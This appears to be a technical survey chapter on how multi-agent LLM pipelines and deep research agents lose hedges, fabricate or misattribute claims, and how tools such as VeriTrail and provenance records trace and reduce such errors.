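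On the ten games where the most was lost, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.65 points out of 5 in the ordinary chain, where notes were written from earlier notes, and 3.47 when they were written from the records. A single agent that played all eight lives and remembered everything averaged 4.24, so about 70% of the loss came from writing notes from notes. Over all 56 games, the loss was smaller, at 0.64 points, and access to the records recovered 0.39 of it. Instructions were not a substitute for the records, since asking for a revision of the old note, or for a ledger of what was confirmed and what was still open, changed the score by at most about 0.3 points on the ten hardest games.

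Liu's chains also show what happens when lost facts can return. GPT-6.1 Sol carried a correct fact into the next note 89% of the time, and supplied a missing one 14% of the time, since each agent had a fresh life to learn from. If a chain keeps correct facts at rate $k$ and gains missing ones at rate $g$, the share of correct facts settles at

$$x = \frac{g}{g + 1 - k},$$

which is 56% here. The share that Liu measured levelled off at about 50%. Without new evidence or access to the original, a pipeline has no legitimate way to gain facts, so $g$ is zero and the share can only fall.

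Many agents keep a running summary of a long conversation and rewrite it as they go. As *MaxIM* (2026) points out, any detail that one version omits is lost unless the model sees it again. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traces one such loss in a summary that the model GPT-6 Luna kept of a user's conversations. As the summary grew, a line about the user's favourite skincare brand moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the text by session 30. The summary then exceeded its word limit, and the system cut text from the end, which removed the brand. By session 50, the only remaining line about skincare concerned the user's niece, so a later stage looking for the user's habits would find the niece's instead.

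### Which experiment a pipeline resembles

A pipeline that summarises summaries is closest to the chains studied by Ghafouri and Ferrara and by Liu. Its designer should expect hedges, percentages and attributions to be lost first, and should let each summariser read the original material wherever it fits. (The section on tracing a final claim covers which levels of hierarchical summarisation introduce errors.) A pipeline that translates or reformats documents is closer to the translation chains, though with a current model the text would probably degrade far more slowly. A strict prompt and a low temperature are simple precautions. Zeng's results apply where one agent briefs another without needing to shorten anything.

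Loops in which one model drafts and another criticises resemble the experiment in *Hallucination Cascade*. They can make an answer more accurate, but the experiment gives no evidence that they make it better supported, unless the critic can read the source documents.

In a research pipeline, the searcher copies passages, the summariser shortens them and the writer interprets the result, often without seeing the passages. Bu and colleagues note that no widely used agent framework limits each agent to its predecessor's message by default, and that AutoGen, for example, passes on the message history. This helps only partly, because a history made up of earlier summaries contains their errors and omissions. To notice that a summary dropped a hedge, the writer needs the passage that contained it.

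## Unsupported claims in deployed research agents

A deep research agent takes a question, searches the web many times and returns a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. These products are publicly available pipelines, so they show how well the rule on unsupported claims holds outside small experiments.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, describe a research agent's work as a loop. The model plans what to look for, a search engine returns pages, and the model summarises what it found before planning again, with the last summary serving as the report. In 20 runs they inspected by hand, the agents averaged about 155 planned actions and 286 claims per run.

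Each summary feeds the next plan, so an unsupported claim can affect what the agent searches for as well as what it writes. If a summary names the wrong founder of a company, the agent may search for that person next. That search will return genuine pages, and later claims about the wrong person may all have good citations.

### Rebuilding the runs and checking the claims

Zhan and colleagues built DeepHalluBench to check whole runs, including the steps before the report. Most commercial agents provide no structured logs, so the team worked from the web pages that users see. They used custom parsers and language models to separate plans, searches and findings, and checked the result by hand against those pages. They then split the plans into single actions and the summaries into single claims.

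An automatic checker examined the claims in two rounds:

1. It compared each claim in the report with the documents cited for it, and each claim in an earlier summary with everything the agent had retrieved. For each claim it picked out up to five relevant passages. An entailment model accepted the claim if it was more than 99% confident, and otherwise a larger language model decided.
2. If a claim with a citation failed, the checker searched all the retrieved documents. It labelled the claim "misattribution" if one of them supported it, and "fabrication" if none did. If a claim from an earlier summary failed, the checker compared it with claims that had already passed, in case it was a reasonable reflection on them.

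A misattributed claim can still satisfy the global rule, because a document in the run supports it, but a reader who follows the citation will not find that support. A fabricated claim breaks the rule even if it is true.

| System | Claims fabricated (%) | Claims misattributed (%) | Actions based on hallucinated claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
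| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | not visible |
| Salesforce (open source) | 10.6 | 21.4 | 0.9 |

Adding the two kinds of faulty claim gives almost the same total, 22% to 23%, for Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen.

These rates come from questions that Zhan and colleagues chose for their tendency to provoke hallucination, so everyday questions would probably produce fewer unsupported claims. They ran two other agents on 322 questions from three existing benchmarks and kept the 25 with the worst average scores from each benchmark. They then made 25 unanswerable questions by changing a detail, such as a date, in answerable ones.

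Gemini did not correctly reject any of the unanswerable questions in two attempts. Salesforce's agent rejected 80% of them, but it got none of the 25 comparable answerable questions right. An agent that always declines to answer makes no unsupported claims, so a low rate of such claims means little unless the agent also answers questions.

Small differences between the systems may not be real. The checker was 95.2% accurate on a standard set of claims about Wikipedia and 87.3% on scientific claims, so its error rate could be as large as the fabrication rates it measured. It may miss support outside the five passages, but its instructions also favour "supported" in doubtful cases and allow common knowledge in intermediate claims. In the hand inspection, two annotators found discrepancies in 71% of the items at first and in 4% after three rounds of revision. They seem to have used the same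 20 runs each time, in which case the 4% is probably optimistic.

### How early errors spread

Zhan and colleagues blame many failures on propagation, in which later steps build on earlier hallucinations. This seems to conflict with the table, where at most 1.8% of actions did so, but at 155 actions per run, the rates range from one such action every three runs to nearly three per run, and a single misdirected search can spoil an answer. The measure also counts only actions, so it leaves out claims that rest on earlier false claims. The paper's separate analysis of spreading errors includes those claims.

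For that analysis, Zhan and colleagues drew a graph of the errors in each run. They used an entailment model to link unsupported claims when one implied the other, and they linked a claim to any later action that relied on it. Only Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce showed enough of their intermediate work for this. In the Gemini and OpenAI runs, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run.

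This is weaker evidence of early damage than it looks, because an error that starts a chain must come before the others. If two linked errors fell at random points in a run, the chance that the earlier one was in the first third would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 56\%.$$

The chance is even higher for longer chains. The links also don't prove that one claim led to the other, because an entailment model will link two claims if the agent merely repeats itself, even if both came from parametric knowledge.

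Zhan and colleagues also had a language model read the runs on questions with short answers and identify the earliest error that caused each wrong answer. For most systems, this was usually a fabricated claim in an intermediate summary. A stronger test would correct that claim and rerun everything after it, but outsiders can't do this with a commercial product. By inserting faults, Bu and colleagues showed that errors propagate through pipelines, but nobody has measured how many errors propagation causes in these agents.

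The agents also drew mostly on documents from their first searches and often neglected later ones, even when those were more relevant. An early mistake may therefore remain in the report even if the agent later finds a page that contradicts it.

### Conclusions that go beyond the cited pages

A claim can have real support in its source and still be too strong. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this "smoothing" and measure it in some of the newest systems in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. One report they examined recommended combining three techniques to keep a very large model fast. The sources showed that each technique could cut costs in particular settings, but none tested the combination.

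Their method extracts a report's main conclusions and then searches all the cited documents twice, once for evidence that supports each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judging model scores the mismatch from 1 (none) to 5. On questions about current AI research, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

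The ranking is more reliable than the rates. Two annotators scored 73 conclusions and gave the same score to only 58% of them, although their scores were almost always within one point. One of the annotators gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judging model had scored 3 or more.

One possible cause, based on the logs, is that the agents opened few of the pages they cited. Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets, typically under 600 characters. A conclusion drawn from a snippet can satisfy the local rule, because the snippet supports it, but omit a qualification that appears further down the page.

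Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the two models the full text of the pages they had cited, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29 | 61 |
| Web search and instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents and instructions | 12 | 25 |

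Each change helped somewhat on its own, but together they cut the rate by more than half. Giving a writing stage the original passages therefore works much better if the prompt also includes an instruction to keep their qualifications.

### Answers to everyday searches

Far more people see Google's AI Overviews, the short generated answers above ordinary search results, than deep research reports. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 of these answers in March and April 2026 by entering trending searches, about half of which concerned sport. They split the answers into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its answer cited.

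The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on the other 1.4%. A claim counted as supported if any cited page supported it, so the 11.0% figure is closer to DeepHalluBench's fabrication rate than to its total. About 42% of the answers had no unsupported claims. Answers with better sources were not noticeably more faithful to them.

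The true rate is probably somewhat below 11%, because Xu and colleagues did not read cited pages on social media and video sites, and some weather pages had changed by the time they copied them. If the social media and video sites supported every claim marked unsupported in the answers that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Human reviewers agreed with all 60 of the checker's "unsupported" verdicts that they sampled.

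Checking that a cited page exists catches few unsupported claims. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of biomedical agents, only 0.7% of 4,863 citations were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran 14 models in their own research agent (*Cited but Not Verified*, 2026). For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, but the linked pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

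More searching lowered the share of claims that sources supported. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some claims may have been wrongly marked as unsupported, because the scoring program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it.

Results from different audits are hard to compare. *DeepTRACE* (2025) classified 97.5% of the statements from Perplexity's deep research mode as unsupported, whereas in DeepHalluBench, 22% of Perplexity's claims were fabricated or misattributed. The questions, the definitions and the product version can all affect these rates, so they are most useful for comparing systems within the same audit.

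### A court order in Mississippi

In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order in a civil rights lawsuit. According to the news site PYMNTS, lawyers for the state pointed out that the order named the wrong parties and referred to allegations that did not appear in the complaint. The court replaced it three days later.

In a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity to synthesise public information from the court's file on the case. The court then published an early draft by mistake. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a cite-checking tool, but this one did not.

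The final review should have stopped the order, but the best time to catch the errors was earlier, when the clerk worked Perplexity's text into the draft and could have compared the parties and allegations with the complaint. A cite-checking tool might have missed these errors, since such tools mainly check references to laws and earlier cases. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all the cases it cites. The second clerk can use the printouts to catch a misquoted case, but will need the complaint to spot an invented allegation.

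Wingate's letter does not include what Perplexity wrote, so outsiders can't tell which errors came from the tool and which from the clerk.

### What outside audits cannot see

Auditors of commercial agents cannot see all of the agents' intermediate work. Grok's web page does not show its planning, and the traces that Zhan and colleagues rebuilt for the other products contain only what each company chose to display. If an agent omits a hedge from a hidden note, the auditor sees only an overconfident sentence in the report.

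In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source research systems. In these systems, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes with citations, and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. They compared sampled sentences with the inputs of the agent that wrote them, checking whether the inputs supported each sentence and whether the citations had carried over.

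In Nvidia's AI-Q, 71% of the researcher's sampled sentences contained errors, as did 31% of the orchestrator's. Searchers that summarised one document at a time had much lower error rates, at 1% in one system and 15% in another. But 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose at the orchestrator, partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reached the reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. An auditor with only the report and its cited pages could easily mistake such a citation error for an invented claim.

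The automatic labels matched human ones on only 76% of 50 sentences, so these shares are approximate, but they were still useful for repairs. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it passages from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. The share of claims supported by their citations then rose by about five percentage points.

Even a complete log cannot establish whether the model relied on the document it cites. When DeepHalluBench labels a claim as misattributed, the agent may have used one document and cited another, or it may have written the claim from memory. A log of opened pages helps only a little, because an agent can learn a fact from a search snippet without opening the page, or open the page and ignore it. An auditor cannot run the earlier test of changing a fact in the sources, because a live agent reads websites that the auditor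 does not control. The company that runs the agent could run it, since it can alter what the search tool returns.

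## Tracing a final claim back through the intermediate texts

A checker that compares a pipeline's final output with the source documents can find an unsupported claim, but it can't show which stage introduced it. In the version of the pain trial where the analyst mistakenly writes 71% and the writer repeats it, comparing the report with the trial document shows that the figure is wrong, but not whether the analyst miscalculated or the writer miscopied a correct figure. Those errors need different fixes. Anyone who kept the intermediate texts can quickly trace the error to the analyst, because 71% appears in the analyst's text and nothing in the extractor's text supports it.

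This is easy to do by hand for three stages, but a GraphRAG answer can draw on more than 100,000 texts. Checking a claim against each of them separately would be expensive, and would also fail for claims that several texts support only jointly. VeriTrail, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft Research, automates the search by working backwards from the final output. It runs after the pipeline has finished, so it can diagnose an error but not stop it from spreading. (The next section covers correction during a run.)

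### The algorithm

VeriTrail needs the graph of a completed run, the claims that Claimify extracts from the final output, and a number $q$, which sets how many failed checks in a row it takes to reject a claim. It handles each claim separately:

1. It starts with $\mathrm{src}(v^*)$, the texts that the last stage read.
2. A program splits these texts into sentences and gives each one an ID. A language model returns the IDs of all sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. The program discards any ID that doesn't exist. The model also summarises the sentences it selected.
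3. A second call gives a verdict of "Fully Supported", "Not Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive". If the model selected no sentences, the verdict is automatically "Not Fully Supported".
4. VeriTrail chooses the next texts to search. After "Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive", it moves to the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence. After "Not Fully Supported", it moves to the inputs of every text it has just searched, in case step 2 missed something.
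5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the only evidence left to trace is in source passages, in which case the latest verdict stands. It rejects the claim earlier if it reaches $q$ "Not Fully Supported" verdicts in a row or runs out of texts to search.

VeriTrail keeps source passages that have already supplied evidence available for later verdicts. Otherwise, it could lose part of the support for a claim that draws on both a source passage and an intermediate text.

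The IDs guarantee that every quoted sentence is genuine, but not that the verdict is correct. For intermediate texts, the second call reads the model's summary of the evidence rather than the quoted sentences, because a sentence such as "He served as its CEO" is unclear by itself. A mistake in that summary can produce a wrong verdict. For source documents, the second call reads the whole passage.

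To locate an error, VeriTrail finds the last round $n$ in which a rejected claim was still "Fully Supported". If $V_e(n)$ is the set of texts that supplied evidence in that round and $V_0$ is the set of source passages, the error stages are

$$\{\mathrm{stage}(v) : v \in V_e(n),\ v \notin V_0\}.$$

In the pain trial, the analyst's text supports the 71% figure in round 1, but the extractor's text does not support it in round 2, so the analyst's stage is the error stage. If the claim fails in each of the first $q$ rounds, the last stage is the error stage. If a rejected claim received some "Inconclusive" verdicts but never "Fully Supported", VeriTrail does not identify an error stage.

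An error stage is the stage where the chain of support breaks, though the text produced there may be accurate. In the earlier example of Ann Lee, the summary supported the claim that she took over as chief executive, but the source did not. VeriTrail would identify the summariser's stage as the error stage, even though the summariser only left something out and the writer drew the wrong conclusion.

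### One supported claim and one unsupported claim

Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate the method with a small GraphRAG graph of 17 texts. One claim in the final answer was that there had been legislative efforts to address the high cost of diabetes-related supplies in the US. VeriTrail accepted it after four rounds:

| Round | Texts searched | Evidence selected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | partial answers | North Carolina is considering a cap on insulin prices, which suggests that insulin adds to the cost of diabetes supplies | Fully Supported |
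| 2 | reports on clusters of entities | North Carolina's legislature is considering the cap | Fully Supported |
| 3 | descriptions of entities | the General Assembly is the body considering the cap | Fully Supported |
| 4 | a passage from a news article | a quotation about the bill to cap insulin | Fully Supported |

A reader can check this claim by reading four sentences, which also show where the wording became broader. The quotation is about insulin in one state, and the remark about diabetes supplies in general first appears in the partial answer. A strict reader might therefore prefer a narrower final claim.

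The unsupported claim was that problems with repairing electric car batteries contribute to sluggish retail car sales in China. VeriTrail first searched the partial answers. It selected a sentence stating that battery disposal and repair "may also contribute" to slow sales, and another about junkyards filling up with old batteries, and its verdict was "Not Fully Supported". It then searched the cluster reports and found only that battery disposal and repair influence China's electric vehicle market, so the claim failed again. Because $q$ was set to 2, VeriTrail rejected the claim after this second failure and named the final answer as the error stage.

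The final answer changed "may contribute" to "contribute", but an earlier stage may also have been at fault. The partial answer linked batteries to slow retail sales, while the sentence from the cluster report mentioned only an influence on the market. When a claim grows stronger over several stages, VeriTrail can identify only one of them. It also rejected this claim without checking any news articles, because the search ended after two failures among the intermediate texts.

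### Detection scores and the choice of q

The tests used 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from GraphRAG's answers to 20 questions about the 1,479 news articles. People labeled 14% of the book claims and 26% of the news claims as unsupported. The strongest competing method retrieved the source passages most similar to the claim, then used the same model, GPT-4o, and the same prompt to judge it.

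The main score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The F1 score for each class combines precision (the share of a checker's labels for that class that are right) with recall (the share of claims in that class that it finds). All figures in the table are percentages, with books first and news second.

| Method | Macro F1 | Unsupported claims caught | Flagged claims that were unsupported |
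|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, $q=1$ | 74.0 / 76.6 | 86.5 / 89.8 | 44.1 / 55.1 |
| VeriTrail, $q=3$ | 84.5 / 79.5 | 70.8 / 55.9 | 75.6 / 84.5 |
| Retrieval | 69.6 / 75.1 | 69.8 / 57.5 | 39.6 / 66.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro reading the whole source | 61.1 / 49.8 | 31.2 / 70.1 | 33.7 / 29.4 |

At $q=3$, VeriTrail caught about as many unsupported claims as retrieval did, but it scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms. Judging by the rates, it wrongly flagged about 22 book claims, compared with about 100 for retrieval, and about 13 news claims, compared with 37.

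At $q=1$, it caught far more unsupported claims but wrongly flagged about 105 book claims and 93 news claims. A higher $q$ reduces false alarms because a claim must fail several times in a row. But it also gives the model more chances to accept an unsupported claim, and a single acceptance resets the count. $q=1$ suits a report that an editor will check anyway, while $q=3$ suits an editor with little time, though it let through 44% of the unsupported news claims.

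A low $q$ also enforces the stricter local rule. Suppose the last stage adds a fact from parametric knowledge that is also in the sources but not in any intermediate text. This claim breaks the local rule but obeys the global one. VeriTrail rejects the claim immediately at $q=1$, but at a higher $q$ it may reach the source passage and accept the claim.

Neither setting is clearly better overall. $q=3$ scored higher on the full set of 20 questions, but $q=1$ scored higher on a subset of seven news questions, 80.7 to 76.9. With $q=5$, which forces VeriTrail to reach the articles before rejecting a claim, the score on the subset was 74.6, barely above retrieval at 74.3.

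Tracing through the intermediate texts was not the main reason for the good scores. Metropolitansky and Larson built a hybrid that traced claims the same way but chose evidence by similarity search instead of having a model read the sentences. It scored at most 61.5 on the subset of the books, below both plain retrieval (66.6) and the full method (69.2), and 77.7 on the news, between retrieval (72.2) and the full method (81.2). A designer who only wants to detect errors could therefore get much of the benefit by having a model select the evidence more carefully. Tracing is mainly useful for finding which stage caused an error.

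The models in these tests are old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and a current model that read an entire book directly might do much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did. VeriTrail also had the highest macro F1 with DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not with Mistral Large.

### Cost

With GPT-4o at $q=3$, checking a claim cost $1.20 for books and $2.12 for news. Human annotation cost $1.65 and $2.41 respectively, and retrieval with 15 passages cost $0.12 and $0.04. GraphRAG's answers contained 28 claims on average, so checking one answer cost about $59. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash at $q=1$ reduced this to about $4.

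VeriTrail does far less work than it would if it read everything, because it follows only the texts that supplied evidence. At $q=3$, it searched 47% of the texts behind a book summary but only 1% of those behind a news answer, which is still more than 1,000 texts per claim. However, once it has accepted a claim in one round, it won't look for contradictions elsewhere in the graph, so it will miss an article that refutes the claim if that article fed into a different branch.

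### Why it made mistakes

Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 60 wrong verdicts from each dataset. They found that VeriTrail accepted unsupported claims mainly because it drew invalid inferences or overlooked part of a claim. For example, one claim about a novel was that Charlie Brown was eager to reunite with her husband Harry. The evidence showed that she was eager to see him, and the model wrongly inferred from this that they were married. In the earlier example about NATO supplying weapons, it overlooked part of the claim.

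It rejected supported claims for more varied reasons, such as missing a heading or failing to connect evidence scattered through a novel. Giving the model more text at once doesn't necessarily solve this, because it also makes relevant sentences easier to miss. On the subset, prompts of 40 sentences worked best for the news and prompts of 160 for the books, and results for both were worse at 320.

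### Where the errors arose

To find out which stages introduce most errors, Metropolitansky and Larson combined the results of 13 versions of VeriTrail on the books and 15 on the news. They counted only claims that a version had correctly rejected and traced to a stage. The intervals are their reported 95% confidence intervals.

| Pipeline | Stage | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical summarisation (books) | 2: summaries of passages | 20% (16–24) |
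| | 3: summaries of those summaries | 47% (42–53) |
| | 4: final summary | 32% (27–37) |
| GraphRAG (news) | 2: entities and relationships | 15% (12–18) |
| | 3: merged descriptions of them | 9% (7–12) |
| | 4: community reports (on clusters of entities) | 41% (36–45) |
| | 5: partial answers | 13% (10–16) |
| | 6: final answer | 22% (19–26) |

For the books, almost four fifths of the errors arose when a model summarised other summaries, although stage 3 had fewer than three texts per book on average. This fits the evidence from summary chains that rewriting summaries does more damage than condensing the original once. For GraphRAG, about 65% of the errors arose in the first four stages, which the system runs once, reusing their output for every question. Correcting a community report could therefore improve many later answers.

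The intervals are too narrow because they count repeated results for one claim as separate evidence. Each version contributed an average of 24 book claims or 32 news claims, largely the same ones each time. Judging from the detection rates, there were only about 32 different unsupported claims for the books and 50 for the news. Realistic intervals could be up to three times as wide, so the 47% for stage 3 could easily be 30% or 65%.

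More importantly, VeriTrail inferred these stages rather than taking them from human labels. If it misses a supporting sentence in an early text, the search stops too soon and the error seems to arise later than it did. The error can also seem to arise too early if VeriTrail wrongly accepts an early text as support. The different versions produced similar distributions, but they all used the same procedure, so they could share the same bias.

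Human labels for other agents suggest that locating errors is hard. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 693 runs from seven agent frameworks in which people had marked the step responsible for a hallucination. The best model tested identified the right step 41.1% of the time, and only 11.6% of the time when the hallucination involved tool use. Labels can also be uncertain. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) studied industrial agents and found moderate agreement between judges, with a kappa of 0.456 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). VeriTrail's error stages are best used to decide where to look first.

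### What a pipeline has to record

Tracing is impossible without the intermediate texts, and developers often discard them. The book summaries came from an older dataset whose creators had not kept everything VeriTrail needed. Metropolitansky and Larson had to regenerate the higher-level summaries, which meant extracting and labelling new claims.

Such records usually start from PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It uses three kinds of node to describe how something came to exist. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or produces data, and an agent is the person or software responsible. In the pain trial, the extractor's text is an entity, the analyst's model call is an activity that used it, and the sentence with the percentage is an entity that the call generated.

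PROV is older than language model agents and has no categories for prompts or model settings. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. For each model call, its software saves the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature. It links these to the tool that made the call and to the data that went in and came out. To use it, the programmer adds one line of code above each tool and wraps the model in a logging function.

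They built it for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a model helps choose the settings for each layer. Each decision affects the next, so one hallucinated value could spoil many layers. With the full graph, an engineer can trace a bad layer back to the prompt and data behind the decision, then forward to whatever else that decision affected. Research pipelines need both searches, one to find the source of a false claim and one to find every report that repeats it.

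A research pipeline should also save the exact text that each search returned, because web pages change. If the log contains only links, an auditor might open a page that no longer contains the text the model read.

### Why a trail shows only a possible derivation

In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues define nine relations between the items in an agent's run. Four of them are easy to confuse when tracing a claim:

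| Relation | Meaning | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | the program gave the text to the model call | read the log |
| Depend-on | the call would have behaved differently without the text | change or remove the text and rerun |
| Derive | one text's content is a transformation of the other's | compare the contents, or rely on the model's own account |
| Support | the text justifies the claim | judge the two contents |

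A model call may use ten passages as input while its output depends on only one. A sentence that misreports a passage is derived from that passage but not supported by it. More detailed logging can't show whether an output depends on a passage or is supported by it, because neither dependence nor support is an event that a program can record. Wang and colleagues therefore advise designers to log each step, then spend the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun steps and on careful human labelling.

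VeriTrail's trail combines Use, which it takes from the graph, with Support, which a model judges. It does not test dependence, so Metropolitansky and Larson describe the trail as showing how an output "may have been derived". In the insulin example, the model that wrote the partial answer may have relied on a different report or on parametric knowledge. Wang and colleagues use "candidate" for a similar case, in which the log shows that content could have passed from a text to a claim but nobody has judged whether the text supports the claim.

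A possible derivation is enough to apply the rule on unsupported claims, but may not be enough to guide repairs. Suppose a community report and the final answer contain the same false statement because the models that wrote them both learned it in training. VeriTrail will identify the report's stage as the source of the error, but correcting the report won't remove the statement from the answer.

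The operator can test this by correcting the report and rerunning only the stages that depend on it. In GraphRAG this could take as few as two calls, one to generate the partial answer from the report and one to generate the final answer. The operator should also repeat those calls a few times with the original report as a control.

### Missing benchmarks and editable logs

Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found that none tests the whole chain, from evidence and tool outputs through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer and any repair. Each family of benchmarks labels at most two of the nine relations, and none of the entries scores whether a system can use its records to repair a faulty run. Wang and colleagues selected the entries by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed some benchmarks. The catalogue omits VeriTrail's two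 datasets, but these would not change the finding because their human labels cover only whether the sources support the final claims.

The other gap is protection against tampering, which Wang and colleagues found no evidence of in the systems they reviewed. As these systems are described, whoever runs the agent could edit, shorten or reorder the log. This hardly matters to a developer debugging their own pipeline, but it matters a great deal to a customer, court or regulator relying on someone else's records.

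One remedy they discuss is to commit to the structure of the log, meaning its items, links and order, so that an outsider could detect deletions and reordering without seeing confidential text. Privacy rules make this harder because they may require the operator to delete the material an auditor would want to check. Protecting the log from tampering also doesn't ensure that the judgements in it are correct. If a model wrongly decided that a passage supports a claim, a secure log will preserve that mistake.

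## Source records and checks at each handoff

A pipeline's designer can attach a provenance record to each claim, listing its source, its evidence and the stages it came through. The designer can also add a check at each handoff to catch errors before they spread. Both measures act earlier than tracing an error after a run, which doesn't help a reader who already has the report.

### Relaying a claim with its record

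Cao and Dou tested provenance records in their five-stage pipeline. They used only claims labelled "not enough info" in FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims checked against Wikipedia. The label means that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters relayed the claims. Some pipelines used one model at every stage, while a mixed pipeline used Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, always in that order.

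In the text-only version, each stage read only the previous stage's text. In the other version, each stage read the claim with its support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return the claim and its record in JSON. No stage received new evidence.

Cao and Dou classified how a claim had changed by running an entailment model in both directions between each output and the original claim. They checked for contradiction first, then used the two entailment results to choose among the other four classes. The examples below are invented and use the original claim "The film came out in France in 2002".

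| Class | Output implies original? | Original implies output? | Example output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | (checked first) | (checked first) | The film did not reach France until 2003. |
| Equivalent | yes | yes | The film's French release was in 2002. |
| Expanded | yes | no | The film came out in France in 2002 and won three awards. |
| Contracted | no | yes | The film came out in 2002. |
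| Drifted or lost | no | no | The film was popular in France. |

A contradiction needed a probability of at least 0.65, and an entailment needed at least 0.30. These thresholds gave the best match with human-reviewed labels on 145 outputs. The table gives the results after the fifth stage, in percent.

| | One model, text only | One model, with records | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with records |
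|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.7 | 97.0 | 31.3 | 95.7 |
| Expanded | 14.7 | 0.5 | 28.9 | 0.7 |
| Contracted | 3.9 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Contradicted | 11.4 | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.1 |
| Drifted or lost | 7.4 | 1.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 |

Much of the drop in equivalent claims in the mixed text-only pipeline happened at the Mistral stage, where the share fell from 79.3% after Llama to 41.6%. Because the order of the models never changed, the experiment can't show whether Mistral relayed claims poorly or whether any model would have done poorly with the text it received.

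Mistral also did worst at preserving the records, returning a complete one in only 64.6% of cases. Granite, the next model in the chain, scored 99.9%, but a stage passed if it returned the record it had received, even if that record was already incomplete. At most 64.6% of the mixed chains therefore kept a complete record throughout. In the single-model pipelines, 84% to 94% of records were complete at each stage. If failures at different stages were independent, only about 60% of chains would have had complete records at all five stages.

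### Provenance or copying

The large gain in equivalent claims may have little to do with provenance. A FEVER claim is usually one short sentence, so there is nothing to summarise. A text-only stage that must write a "concise verified summary" of it will probably rephrase or pad it, whereas a stage that fills in a JSON field for the claim's text can copy it. The models seem to have copied the claims. Over the first three stages of the mixed pipeline with records, every output was equivalent to the original, and the measured change in meaning was zero to three decimal places.

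Zeng's relay experiments support this explanation, because a capable model kept nearly all the facts, even in plain prose, when told to pass on everything. Cao and Dou did not test the parts of their framework separately. A version with the JSON format but no source or support status would show how much the format contributes, and a text-only version with the instruction "copy this claim exactly" would show how much the task matters.

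Their measure also rewards the wrong outcome for a pipeline that follows the rule on unsupported claims. Every claim in the test was unsupported, so the 97.0% means that nearly all of them reached the end intact. Some of the text-only outputs counted as contradicted or lost may have been improvements, for instance if a model wrote that it had found no evidence for the claim. The records can help only if somebody acts on the support status, and Cao and Dou state that their framework neither verifies nor blocks claims.

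### Whether a label survives a real summary

A summary may keep a fact but drop the marker attached to it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 workplace scenarios in which some facts came with markers such as "not confirmed", "Alex told me this privately" or "do not include in the final report". A model then summarised each scenario for the next agent. When the limit was 25 words, GPT-5-mini kept almost all the facts that the next agent needed, with a survival score of 0.997 out of 1. The score was 0.48 for hedges and 0.29 for notes about whose information it was.

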